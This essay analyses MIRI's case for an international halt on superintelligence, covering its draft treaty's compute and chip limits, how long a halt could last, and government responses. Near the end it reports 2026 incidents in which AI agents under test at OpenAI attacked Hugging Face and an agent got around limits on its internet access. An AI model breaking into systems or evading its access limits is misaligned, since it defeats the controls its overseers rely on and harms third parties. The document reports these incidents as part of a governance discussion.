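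Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a case very close to a weak pivotal act, in which AI systems less intelligent than people lead to a medical technology that raises some researchers well past Einstein's level. They think those researchers still probably couldn't solve alignment and build a safe superintelligence quickly enough during an arms race. This is the closest they come to a published verdict on AI-assisted enhancement. They object that it would be too slow, not that the AI would be too dangerous, and they suggest that carefully targeted AI for biotechnology might speed up the work.

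They also treat the halt and enhancement as separate political questions. People who want to outlaw enhancement can support the halt now and argue about enhancement once the immediate danger has passed.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's technical governance team has described what a halt might require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. These two would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could make new decisions only by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. Other countries would have a reason to join because members would not sell AI chips to outsiders.

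The main limits concern training, which the draft measures in arithmetic operations, and chips, which it measures against Nvidia's H100.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it first |
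| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Owning a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research towards more capable or cheaper general AI, or better AI chips | Monitored or banned |

Some existing models exceed the main limit. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones that large. The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training, because 16 H100s running at full speed would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

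Inspectors would also interview AI researchers. Scher and colleagues think about 5,000 of them work at the leading companies. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. If a country inside or outside the coalition seemed about to build a superintelligence, members would normally begin with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb its data centres, but they could not use force to take territory or overthrow its government. The plan therefore still relies on force, like Yudkowsky's example of burning all GPUs, but states would use it under published rules and would not need a superhuman AI.

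The draft doesn't fully fit the enhancement plan. Its suggested conditions for ending the halt include an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years and an established consensus about which methods work, but not smarter researchers. Yudkowsky thinks today's institutions can't tell real alignment work from bogus work, so on his view the field could reach a wrong consensus.

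### Whether a halt could last for decades

Scher and colleagues want a halt of "potentially decades". They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also not be enough.

Enhancement would take much longer than five years. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's interview, a gene-editing developer guessed that scientists would be able to create exceptionally intelligent children in five to eight years. If those children needed another 20 to 25 years to grow up and start research, they would begin work 25 to 33 years into the halt. They would then need the years or decades that Yudkowsky and Soares allow for alignment.

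Few arms-control agreements between rival powers have lasted that long. The draft borrows from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which lasted nearly 30 years until the United States withdrew in 2002, and from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which ended in 2019 after 31 years. A halt that lasted as long as either treaty might end about when the first enhanced children were starting work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, has lasted since 1970, but four countries have built nuclear weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside their agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so an agreement with as many gaps as the Non-Proliferation Treaty could fail even if it lasted.

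Better algorithms would also weaken the limits, which is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research. Even if the restrictions made a threefold improvement in efficiency take ten years instead of one, the computing needed to build an equally capable AI would fall 27-fold over 30 years. The coalition would then have to lower its limit from 10²⁴ operations to about 4 × 10²² to stay equally safe. It might manage that, but it might not be able to manage a completely new way of building AI, which could need far fewer chips and give little warning.

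Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement may not last long enough. They worry about countries that stay outside it and about secret projects run by member states. They say leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that such a project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves. One person discussing the interview could barely see a route to any ban, and saw no route to one thorough enough to stop reckless developers for ten or twenty years.

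Another reader thought a long halt would be dangerous even if it held. Technology already helps dictators watch their citizens, and if countries rarely escape such rule, more of the world will fall under it over time. The gene-editing developer replied that the world has on the whole become more democratic, and that an aligned AGI would probably serve whoever owned it. Scher and colleagues admit that their inspections could be misused, but think a superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people would be a much greater threat to freedom.

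If a halt collapsed after 15 years, ordinary alignment researchers might have used the extra time well. But children conceived through a technique that took five to eight years to develop would still be under ten.

### Whether the halt would stop the research it is meant to allow

Genetic enhancement could continue almost unchanged. The draft encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery, and growing eggs or editing stem cells requires no AI chips. The largest biological AI models might need exemptions. ESM3, a 2024 protein model, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train. The technical body could grant such exemptions for medical technology.

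A halt would hinder uploading more than enhancement. Scher and colleagues list connectome mapping and brain-inspired AI among the fields the coalition might restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A thorough halt would have to control research on how brains learn, and uploading depends on that research. The draft also restricts work on more efficient AI chips, and this would make it harder to run uploads much faster than people.

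A working upload might even break the agreement. The draft defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition or learning, among other things, and counts any learning process that optimises such a system's parameters as training. An upload that learned from experience would arguably fit both definitions. Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate for a mouse brain with simplified neurons implies that simulating a human brain would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, if each neuron needed the same amount of computing. At that rate, an upload running at normal speed would need an inspector's approval to learn for more than a day. It would pass the absolute limit in about three months, or in a little over two hours at 1,000 times human speed.

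The coalition could exempt uploads, but it would then have to decide which brain-like programs qualified, without the clear criteria that Soares hopes for. Biological enhancement is much easier to combine with the halt, and it is the kind of enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in their supplement.

### Why MIRI does not fund enhancement itself

Readers of the 2024 strategy update asked why MIRI wasn't investing heavily in enhancement or uploading. In reply, someone who appears to be on MIRI's staff expressed interest in promising approaches, but called it "pretty unlikely" that MIRI should work on them directly instead of encouraging others. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not experts in the relevant biotechnology, but offer to introduce funders, researchers and policymakers to one another.

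This is a sensible division of labour for a small institute whose staff know about AI, but it doesn't settle whether others should wait for a halt before starting. Without a halt, money for uploading would probably come too late to matter. In early 2024, forecasters answering a public question gave uploads only a 1 percent chance of arriving before AGI. But if a halt is likely to be short or fragile, trained researchers and tested methods need to be ready when it begins. Only an indefinite halt would leave time to build the field from nothing, and the history of treaties gives little reason to count on one.

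The gene-editing developer also feared that a pause would be wasted, and thought it would be unfortunate if the world got one and nobody had a plan for using it. But the developer still thought that smart people working on alignment now were most likely to solve it.

### How governments have responded since 2023

MIRI took a new interest in governments after the response to warnings about AI in 2023 surprised it. In March, Yudkowsky argued in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and MIRI found the reactions of many non-specialists quite reasonable. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic then signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a United States Senate forum later that year, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by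 asking participants how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

MIRI would not have predicted that at the start of the year. It still thought such policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later.

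Public interest then faded. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, people began using AI for work and school and stopped discussing the end of the world. MIRI responded by speaking more bluntly. An Astral Codex Ten review of the 2025 book says MIRI believed the public was tired of carefully tested messages and might turn against AI if somebody stated the case plainly. Late in 2025, tens of thousands signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely.

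The incidents of 2026 alarmed people inside the industry. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agence France-Presse's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) describes the scale of the attack. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models later that month after an agent got around limits on its internet access.

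Governments have moved more cautiously. President Trump at first rejected AI guardrails, and in September Axios quoted him as saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president. On 25 September, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). The Chinese statement calls it simply an AI dialogue. The next exchange is due by November.

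Four days later, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 4 October, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

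Politicians appear to have been responding to the incidents and to warnings from executives, and there is no sign that AI persuasion played a part. Neither the accord nor the talks with China limit the size of a training run. The talks do involve the two countries that would lead the coalition, and they resemble the first stage that Scher and colleagues propose, in which states build confidence and exchange information before they accept restrictions. But a channel for discussing incidents is mainly useful after something has gone wrong, and MIRI's plan requires governments to impose a halt before anyone trains the dangerous system.
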